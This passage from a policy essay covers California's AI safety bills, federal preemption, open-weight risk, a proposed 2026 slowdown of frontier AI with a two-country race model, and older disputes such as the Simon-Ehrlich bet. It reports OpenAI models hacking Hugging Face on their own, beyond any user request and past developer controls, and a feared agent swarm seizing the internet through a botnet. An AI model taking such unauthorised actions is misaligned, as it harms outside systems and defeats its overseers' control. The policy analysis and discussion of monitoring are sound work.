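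Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill's list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls, provided that the event "demonstrably" raised the risk of mass harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the hack raised this risk, but it would at least have had to consider the question within 72 hours. The bill's annual audits would also have begun in 2026. METR and Redwood got access only because OpenAI agreed to it, and they agreed, as a condition, not to examine how well the company had responded.

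In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as an answer to an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed. A law that produces evidence lets them learn before they commit to further rules. The report also calls for California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state hears about serious incidents. Several of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

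The hack exposed a weakness in that defense. SB 53 mostly requires reports after someone has been hurt, but a state needs to hear about near misses to get early warning. The public has also seen little of what the law collects, because the first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

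The state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

California has since reconsidered much of what it gave up in 2025. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the recommendations were due on November 16 and lists two newer laws on auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened. One incident seems to have influenced OpenAI and Newsom more than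 two years of argument about forecasts did.

### Attempts to override the states

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. The federal government has tried to limit such laws, but two attempts in Congress failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and Republicans later dropped a block on state AI laws from a defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). President Trump then issued an order in December 2025 that set up the task force to sue states. In March 2026 the White House went further and released a framework asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. The framework called development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans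 press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July the two backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency and incident reports and, unlike SB 53, require independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September Senate draft would go further, overriding state AI laws but imposing a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models.

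SB 1047 centered on a duty of care. People who opposed that bill because a state had written it can consistently support the Senate draft, but people who opposed liability itself cannot. Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, so the dispute over preemption is partly about which rules would replace the state laws.

### Open weights and the marginal-risk test

The main attempt to put the open-source dispute on an empirical footing came out while the legislature was debating SB 1047. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), proposed judging a released model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Their test has six steps:

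1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

A study showing that a chatbot can explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, fails at the fourth step if a library book explains it equally well. Kapoor and Bommasani's team found that most existing studies skipped some of the steps, and that there was too little evidence to measure the added risk of cyberattacks or bioweapons. They thought the added risk was clearer for fake sexual images of real people.

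Both California bills contain a version of the test, because neither counts harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere. They differ on which sources count. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to any source except a model large enough for the bill to cover, so a small open model would have counted. Under SB 53, no general-purpose AI model counts, whatever its size, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's free model gives the same one.

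That difference matters more as open models improve. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, compared with the models already available. Twenty releases could each pass and together add 4 points. Once one laboratory has released a dangerous model, the next laboratory's equally dangerous model adds almost no further risk by this measure, though it might add a great deal compared with the internet of 2022. The test is still a good way to study one release, but the result depends heavily on the baseline, and people who disagree about open weights have a reason to choose different baselines.

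The evidence has also changed since 2024. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Most of the models known to have done this are closed, but if the best open models are only months behind, the earlier finding that the evidence was thin will soon stop being reassuring.

Most of the strongest open models now come from China, and the campaign for American alternatives has brought together parts of the open-source and national-security communities. People who fear that the world will build on Chinese technology will see a rule that discourages American releases as helping China, even if they care little about open source.

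The same lead has divided the two communities over Chinese models. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's release, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill, which did not pass, to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics said the bill could make it a crime to download a Chinese open model. Many open-source developers build on these models and regard downloading them as ordinary research.

Wiener thinks the lead limits what any state law can do. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because countless open models, many from overseas, are already free to download and modify. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese lab with no business in the state.

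## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

Neither of California's bills would have limited how fast companies improve their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, asked for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The essay called on companies, and eventually governments, to slow the improvement of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Several of his rivals publicly agreed within days. Seventeen days after the essay came out, six companies signed an accord at the White House that does not limit how fast they improve their models.

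### From AI 2040 to Amodei's essay

The AI Futures Project had already proposed a longer slowdown in July with its scenario *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI speeds up its own development beyond anyone's control. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox describe the years in between as a cautious decade for solving alignment, spreading power over the technology widely and keeping the changes reversible.

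Under this plan, several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, and each could see what the others were doing. Kokotajlo knew that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense, but he told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably wouldn't listen.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

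Amodei's essay followed on September 12 and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. METR's later measurements at Anthropic support this. The other was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The 12 months end in September 2027, but if no takeover has happened by then, it will be hard to tell whether a swarm could have done it.

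His plan has three steps, which he thought could overlap:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
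- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection was about what researchers could do with the extra time, so a person could reject the 2023 letter and support the 2026 essay without having changed their view of the danger.

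### The first week of responses

Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman wanted US regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

Much of the argument was about China. Amodei told CBS News on September 13 that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. On September 15 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI labs should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead was important.

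These remarks appear in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in Global Times, a newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls. Qi also quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said on September 14 that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the global governance of AI. Guo called for open development that benefits everyone, without accepting or rejecting a slowdown.

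### What the objectors doubted

Trump's objection is about the danger itself, so it is a forecast premise, and worse incidents could change his mind. Johnson's is harder to classify. He was assuming that China would keep going, since a moratorium costs the United States its lead only in that case. He may also think the lead matters more than the risk, which would be a value premise. Asking him whether he would support a slowdown that China had verifiably joined could help settle this. He was also rejecting a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed.

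Several Chinese commentators doubted the companies' motives. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Global Times that American firms were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the proposal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

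Amodei's own proposals make this suspicion more plausible. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic also had money at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

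A selfish motive would not show that the danger is small or that slowing would fail to reduce it. But the motive does matter when outsiders have to rely on a company's word about risks that only the company can measure, which is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the companies.

Others put growth first, including Trump, who promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. But a person who cares mostly about growth could still support a slowdown. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up that position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that the slowdown in *AI 2040* would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Whether a slowdown would reduce growth much is therefore partly a question of cause and effect.

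### A race between two countries

A simple example shows how forecasts of the danger and of the other country's behavior combine with a view of what matters. Two countries each choose to race or to slow down. A country that races alone gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is *p* if both race, *p*/2 if only one does and zero if neither does. The table gives one country's expected result.

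| | The other country races | The other country slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −100*p* | 10 − 50*p* |
| **Slow** | −10 − 50*p* | 0 |

If the other country races, racing is better when −100*p* is greater than −10 − 50*p*, which happens when *p* is below 20%. If the other country slows, racing is better when 10 − 50*p* is greater than 0, which also happens when *p* is below 20%. So whatever the other country does, a country does best to race if *p* is below 20% and to slow if it is above 20%.

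Suppose one government believes that *p* is 25% and the other believes that it is 1%. The worried government slows, because it expects to lose 22.5 by slowing and 25 by racing. The unworried one races and expects to gain 9.5. Both place the same value on winning, losing and avoiding catastrophe, and differ only in their forecast.

Now suppose both believe that *p* is 10%. Both race, and each expects to lose 10. If they could agree to slow down, and each could verify that the other had, neither would lose anything. An agreement would also help at 1%, where it would spare each of them a loss of 1, and at any *p* above zero, because −100*p* is then less than 0. A country that slows alone at 10% expects to lose 15 instead of 10, so a government that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will keep racing until it has a deal. Ma described this behavior, but it doesn't prove that anyone is lying.

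A deal is harder to make when the forecasts differ. The government whose forecast is 1% expects to gain 9.5 without an agreement, because its worried rival slows anyway, and it would lose that gain by agreeing. The worried government would save 22.5 through a deal, so it could offer its rival something worth 15, which would leave both better off by their own estimates. If the worried government were the American one, it could offer access to advanced chips, but Amodei wants to keep those from China.

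Racing may also bring benefits that both countries share, such as new medicines. If each country gains 5 from them, its expected payoff when both race becomes 5 − 100*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 5%, so neither country would then want the agreement, even if verifying it had no drawbacks. Two governments that put *p* at 3% would each expect to gain 2 from racing, so they would turn down the agreement even if they were not reckless and trusted each other.

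The shared gain also changes what a worried government does. If its rival races, a government that puts the danger at 25% now expects to lose 20 by racing and 22.5 by slowing, so it races. If its rival slows, it does better to slow as well. A government that puts the danger between 20% and 30% wants to match its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do as well as on its estimate of the danger.

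Verification can also be part of the calculation. Without the shared gain, suppose that both governments have promised to slow and believe that *p* is 10%. A government that cheats in secret expects to gain 5, but if inspectors catch it, the other goes back to racing and the cheater expects to lose 10. Cheating therefore has a negative expected value if inspectors catch it more than a third of the time. Inspections have to be better when governments fear AI less. If both believe *p* is 1%, a secret cheater expects to gain 9.5 and a return to the race costs it only 1, so inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of cheats.

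### What the example leaves out

The assumption that one racer creates only half the risk matters a great deal. If a lone racer creates the full risk *p*, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, however large *p* is, because it loses 100*p* if it races and 10 + 100*p* if it slows. This is the best version of the argument that the United States can't slow down while China races. Someone could reply that a lone racer has room to be more careful, though nobody has good evidence on how much more.

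The example also treats *p* as fixed. Amodei objects to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he denies that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that careful developers can make the risk very small. Better safety methods lower *p*, but in the example this can leave both countries worse off. If both put the risk at 25%, they slow down and lose nothing. If better methods cut the risk to 15%, both race, and each expects to lose 15.

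Real countries can slow down a little, watch what the other does and adjust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited strategic arms. This makes cooperation easier than if they had to choose only once. But companies make many of the decisions, there are more than two racers, and open models let a country that has slowed down catch up cheaply, all of which make cooperation harder. Unlike the two sides here, the leader and the follower also face different gains and losses. A leader may be giving up an advantage, while a follower may see the agreement as a way to make its second place permanent.

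### How much time a slowdown has to buy

People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In his November 30 essay he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI overall.

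The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

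This is mostly a causal dispute about how much a year of research improves safety, but the answer decides whether an agreement with China is necessary or only helpful. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead shrinks by one month for every month of delay. A four-month lead, which was the AI Futures Project's own, possibly low, estimate, would be gone after stopping for four months or working at half speed for eight. Either way, the slowdown adds at most four months of research time before China catches up. Even a twelve-month lead would only just cover the shorter of Amodei's two figures.

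Two things could lengthen that time. Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too. Chip controls might also widen the lead, which is one reason Amodei wants them. The MIRI team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead proposes a global halt and lists the loss of the American lead among its costs.

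Chip controls also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Li and other Chinese commentators see American AI policy as an effort to preserve US dominance, and each new restriction reinforces that view. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move, but a hotline would not require either country to slow down.

Lifland's plan to pause first has a different weakness, which is that it depends partly on what China's leaders believe about AI risk. In the example, a worried country that slows alone gives an unworried rival what it wants and gets nothing in return. The threat to resume racing works only if the rival believes it, and without the shared gain, a government that thinks the risk is 25% would act against its own interest by carrying it out. A rival that is also worried would not need the threat, and a pause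 might help convince it that the danger is real.

### The antitrust obstacle

Rival companies are in much the same position as the two countries. Each may prefer that all of them slow down but may lose customers if it slows alone. A verifiable agreement would solve this, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies usually make them to raise prices or hold back products. An agreement to release better models more slowly would also hold back products.

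Amodei warned in his first essay that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. Antitrust law does not ban companies from holding the same opinion, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the statements were more than a shared opinion.

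Even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less. A waiver would protect them, but it could also protect companies that use safety as a cover for dividing up the market, as skeptics suspect. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

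A law that limited every company's speed would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with one another. The legislation Amodei proposed in November has this advantage, but Congress would have to pass it, and the House speaker has said that the companies can regulate themselves.

### What the companies agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, left the companies to do roughly that. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to machines that far surpass people.

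Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, including for signs that a model is hacking systems it should not touch. An internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls, and an independent board committee oversees all of it. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves room for later laws. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

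On December 3 the White House added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

| Amodei's proposal in September | The position in early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access that employees have | Outside auditors by December 31; Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators |
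| Common safety standards | Regular meetings on standards, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31 |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Steps toward a US–China hotline, separate from the accord |
| A government requirement for other companies to match Anthropic's first step | Voluntary commitments, with laws possible later |

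The signatories and their hosts gave different reasons for supporting the accord. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others train on, said that "safety is how trust is earned". Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". Trump saw the accord as proof that the industry could police itself.

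This is another incompletely theorized agreement, and it was possible because audits and safety teams cost little compared with slowing down. The signatories could not have agreed so easily on a speed limit, which would have reduced the companies' revenue and perhaps lost the country its lead. In the two-country example, a speed limit is worth those losses only at some levels of risk.

The agreement also depends on how seriously the companies take their own auditors. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reports problems would not have been enough, because people inside the company had already reported them. The board committee is meant to keep executives from ignoring such warnings, but the accord gives nobody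 outside the company the power to stop a release.

Supporters have kept pushing for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December 2, OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz wants a slowdown too, but complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

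## A wager, an expert panel and shared scenarios in three earlier disputes

The companies that signed the White House accord never had to compare their forecasts. In three older disputes, people with rival expectations tried to deal with their disagreement directly. Two academics bet on metal prices, and the bet had a clear winner but did not change either man's mind. Researchers in Denver had ballistics experts score police bullets, and the dispute ended in a choice that everyone accepted. A group of South Africans worked together to write and agree on four stories about their country's future, but it is hard to tell how much these influenced policy.

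### Five metals and ten years

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought people would solve such problems. As Desrochers and Geloso (2023) summarize his reasoning, when a resource becomes expensive in a free market, people look for more of it, use it more efficiently and develop substitutes, so the price rise can only be temporary.

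In 1980 Simon offered to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. Anyone who disagreed could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They first proposed $2,000 per metal, but the final stake was $200.

Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* describes the terms as a futures contract. On paper, Simon promised to sell Ehrlich's side the metal that $1,000 would buy in 1980, ten years later and at 1980 prices. If the metal was worth more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was worth less, Ehrlich's side would. Simon took the larger risk, because Ehrlich's side could not lose more than $1,000, while he would have owed $2,000 if prices had tripled.

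In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. The price of the basket had fallen to about $424, although the world's population had grown by some 800 million. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) uses average prices for each year, which differ a little from the September prices that settled the bet. By that measure, the prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and that of copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper.

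### How the bet would have gone in other decades

The starting date helped Simon. In the last chapter of *The Bet*, a history of the dispute, Sabin (2013) points out that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices. Strikes in Chile and political trouble in Zaire and Zimbabwe had also made copper unusually expensive, according to the Independent Institute.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet with prices from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods and 59.5% of the 84 periods lasting 25 years. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, also find that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully chosen portfolio. The 61.6% is much less certain than it looks, because the 99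 periods overlap heavily and only ten separate decades fit into the data.

Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data analysis, checked each metal separately and found that the two men would each have won about half the time. Prices in 2020 were not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Ritchie considers a ten-year bet a poor test of either man's theory but thinks the long record favors Simon.

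A basket with equal money in each metal favors whoever bets on a rise, which helps reconcile these results. Suppose $200 worth of tin doubles in price and $200 worth of copper halves. The basket goes from $400 to $500, even though one metal rose by the same factor as the other fell. Ehrlich could therefore win most decades even if metal prices had no long-run trend. This probably explains part of the advantage Kiel and colleagues found, though the period they studied also included the steep price rises of the 2000s.

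### Why neither man changed his view

Ehrlich said that the bet "doesn't mean anything". In a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he compares Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues considered renewable resources a better measure of the planet's condition than metals, but had gone along with the bet anyway. In 2011 he still expected society to collapse.

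Losing the bet gave Ehrlich only a modest reason to change his mind. Suppose he was 90% sure of his theory, and thought that metal prices had a 30% chance of falling over the decade if he was right and a 60% chance if Simon was. Once they had fallen, his confidence should have dropped to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.33, or about 82%.

In the terms of the eight-week exchange on AI risk, metal prices were a weak crux. But Ehrlich had also predicted famines in the 1970s, a much stronger test of his theory, and he kept the theory when they did not happen. The weakness of the bet therefore only partly explains why losing it did not change his mind.

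Simon had won the wager, so he had even less reason to reconsider. Sabin thinks Simon took far too much comfort from other people's failed predictions. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner, but this was partly because environmentalists' warnings had led to regulation.

The loser of a bet on the climate reacted the same way, though he came from the other side of the debate. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist who doubted the importance of the greenhouse effect, bet $100 against the climate scientist James Hansen. Hansen would win if a single year set record temperatures for the land, the ocean surface and the lower atmosphere. He won within six months, when 1990 set all three records. Ellsaesser told Meadows that Hansen had "lucked out".

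Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a rematch. In 1995 Simon offered to bet on any trend in material human welfare. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied by offering to bet $1,000 that each of 15 trends would get worse over ten years. The trends included global temperature, carbon dioxide and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused, comparing the offer to asking someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics to bet on the condition of the track.

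Simon would have lost 11 of the 15 bets, but some of those losses would have been weak evidence about welfare. The blog post *Truth Serum* quotes researchers who scored the bets and counted cropland per person as a win for Ehrlich and Schneider simply because the population had grown. Simon could have conceded that forecast and replied that farmers now grew more food on less land.

The two men therefore disagreed mainly about a causal question, whether shortages lead to enough invention to overcome them. Metal prices were only an indirect sign of the answer. The dispute was also partly about values, since Sabin asks whether people would want to live in the resulting world even if Simon is right that they could prosper in it. Sabin told Grist that the bet proves only that the prices of five metals fell in the 1980s.

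The bet needed little more than two men who accepted the same public prices and a fixed date and were willing to lose money and face in public. No policy depended on the result, so nobody with authority had to take part. That also made the result easy to misuse. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), written in the month Ehrlich died, describes Simon as a skilled self-promoter who eagerly pressed for another bet. Conservative commentators later cited the result as proof that environmentalists were fearmongers, and some extended the charge to climate science, which the bet had not tested.

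Another blog post, *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*, defends bets, arguing that they make people tone down exaggerated claims. Ehrlich is a poor example of this. According to Reason, he predicted in 1990 that the population would collapse between 2000 and 2010, and in 2013 he and his wife gave humanity a 10% chance of avoiding a collapse through starvation.

### Denver's dispute over police bullets

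In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said the old bullets too often failed to stop a person from shooting back, and that the new ones were less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* records the counterargument that the international rules permit only fully jacketed bullets and so would rule out the traditional police bullet too.

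The city held public hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support it. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, thought the participants had confused the policy question of what a bullet should accomplish with the ballistics question of what a particular bullet does to a body. Because people argued for one bullet or another, officials were judging ballistics and ballistics experts were judging policy, both outside their expertise.

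Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes what Hammond and Adelman did:

1. They asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered. The answers came down to stopping effectiveness (the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders.
2. They had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each of these effects.
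3. They looked to the policymakers for weights, meaning how much each effect should count. The policymakers could not agree, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally.
4. They combined the weights with the ratings to compare the bullets.

The experts' ratings changed the argument by showing that a bullet could be better at stopping people and also less dangerous. Both sides had assumed that a bullet that stopped people better would also hurt them more. The ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates, but stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound.

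Invented scores show how the method works. Each bullet gets a score from 0 to 100 on each effect, and higher is always better.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed bullet | 20 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Police chief's choice | 80 | 30 | 30 | 47 |
| Alternative | 60 | 70 | 70 | 67 |

The alternative is better than the old bullet on every effect, so it scores higher whatever the weights are. It also scores higher than the chief's choice unless stopping gets more than two-thirds of the total weight. So people can disagree a good deal about the weights and still choose the same bullet.

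Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that had greater stopping effectiveness than the old one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

### Objections to the bullet study

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist, admired the study and had evidence that equal weights work well. In one comparison, graduate students tried to predict other students' first-year grades from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum of the measures had a correlation of 0.60. Different weights often produce similar rankings. If two measures are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second double.

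This evidence applies only partly to Denver. A researcher can check predicted grades against real ones, but no later measurement could show that an officer's safety deserves the same weight as an injury to a suspect. Dawes also notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, so any choice of weights would have picked one of those eight. The method could therefore rule out most bullets without settling the dispute over values. But among the eight, a bullet that was better at stopping people was always more harmful, so the choice between them depended on the weights.

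Equal weights were also less neutral than they sound, because two of the three effects were almost the same. Avoiding harm therefore received about two-thirds of the weight and stopping people one-third. A police officer who understood this could have objected, while someone who cared most about injuries would have been pleased.

Other critics doubt that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, considers a proposed "science court" that would rule only on facts, and imagines it hearing a claim that apple juice is harmful. Showing that something has no effect is inherently hard, so the judges must decide how much proof to demand and from whom, which depends partly on which mistake they think is worse. Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues more generally that values enter scientific reasoning itself, not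 only the choice of what to study. A ballistics expert who is unsure how badly a bullet would injure someone must also decide how much proof to demand, and a cautious rating favors one side of the dispute.

Hammond's view of conflict suited the Denver case. According to *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, in 1965 he proposed treating some conflicts as purely cognitive, without examining the motives or values of the people involved. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, are more sympathetic and present his work on separating facts from values as an important contribution. But in Denver, choosing a bullet could not address the concerns of people who worried mainly about how often the police shot people, or whom they shot.

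I would call the Denver dispute one about values that included a large factual mistake. Both sides had assumed that bullets lay on a single line from harmless and ineffective to deadly and effective. If they had been right, the experts could have described the trade-off, but the city council would still have had to make it. Correcting the mistake helped because it revealed a bullet that both sides preferred to the old one. It also helped that the council had the authority to decide, that the parties accepted the same experts' ratings, and that there were many bullets to choose from.

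### The Mont Fleur scenarios

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk of South Africa announced that he would release Nelson Mandela, legalize Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) and other opposition parties, and begin talks on a political transition. Civil war was still possible. The left-wing opposition started a project to explore the country's options and brought in Adam Kahane, who had led scenario work at the oil company Shell (Kahane 2018, *Transformative Scenario Planning*). The group first met in September 1991 at the Mont Fleur conference center outside Cape Town, according to *An Invention Born of Necessity*, a chapter of Kahane's book on the method.

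The 22 participants included politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people. Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni of the ANC later became finance minister and head of the central bank. Others were bitter opponents, but Kahane describes Johann Liebenberg, a white mining executive, calmly summarizing the views of Mosebyane Malatsi of the Pan Africanist Congress, including Malatsi's description of the government as an "illegitimate, racist regime".

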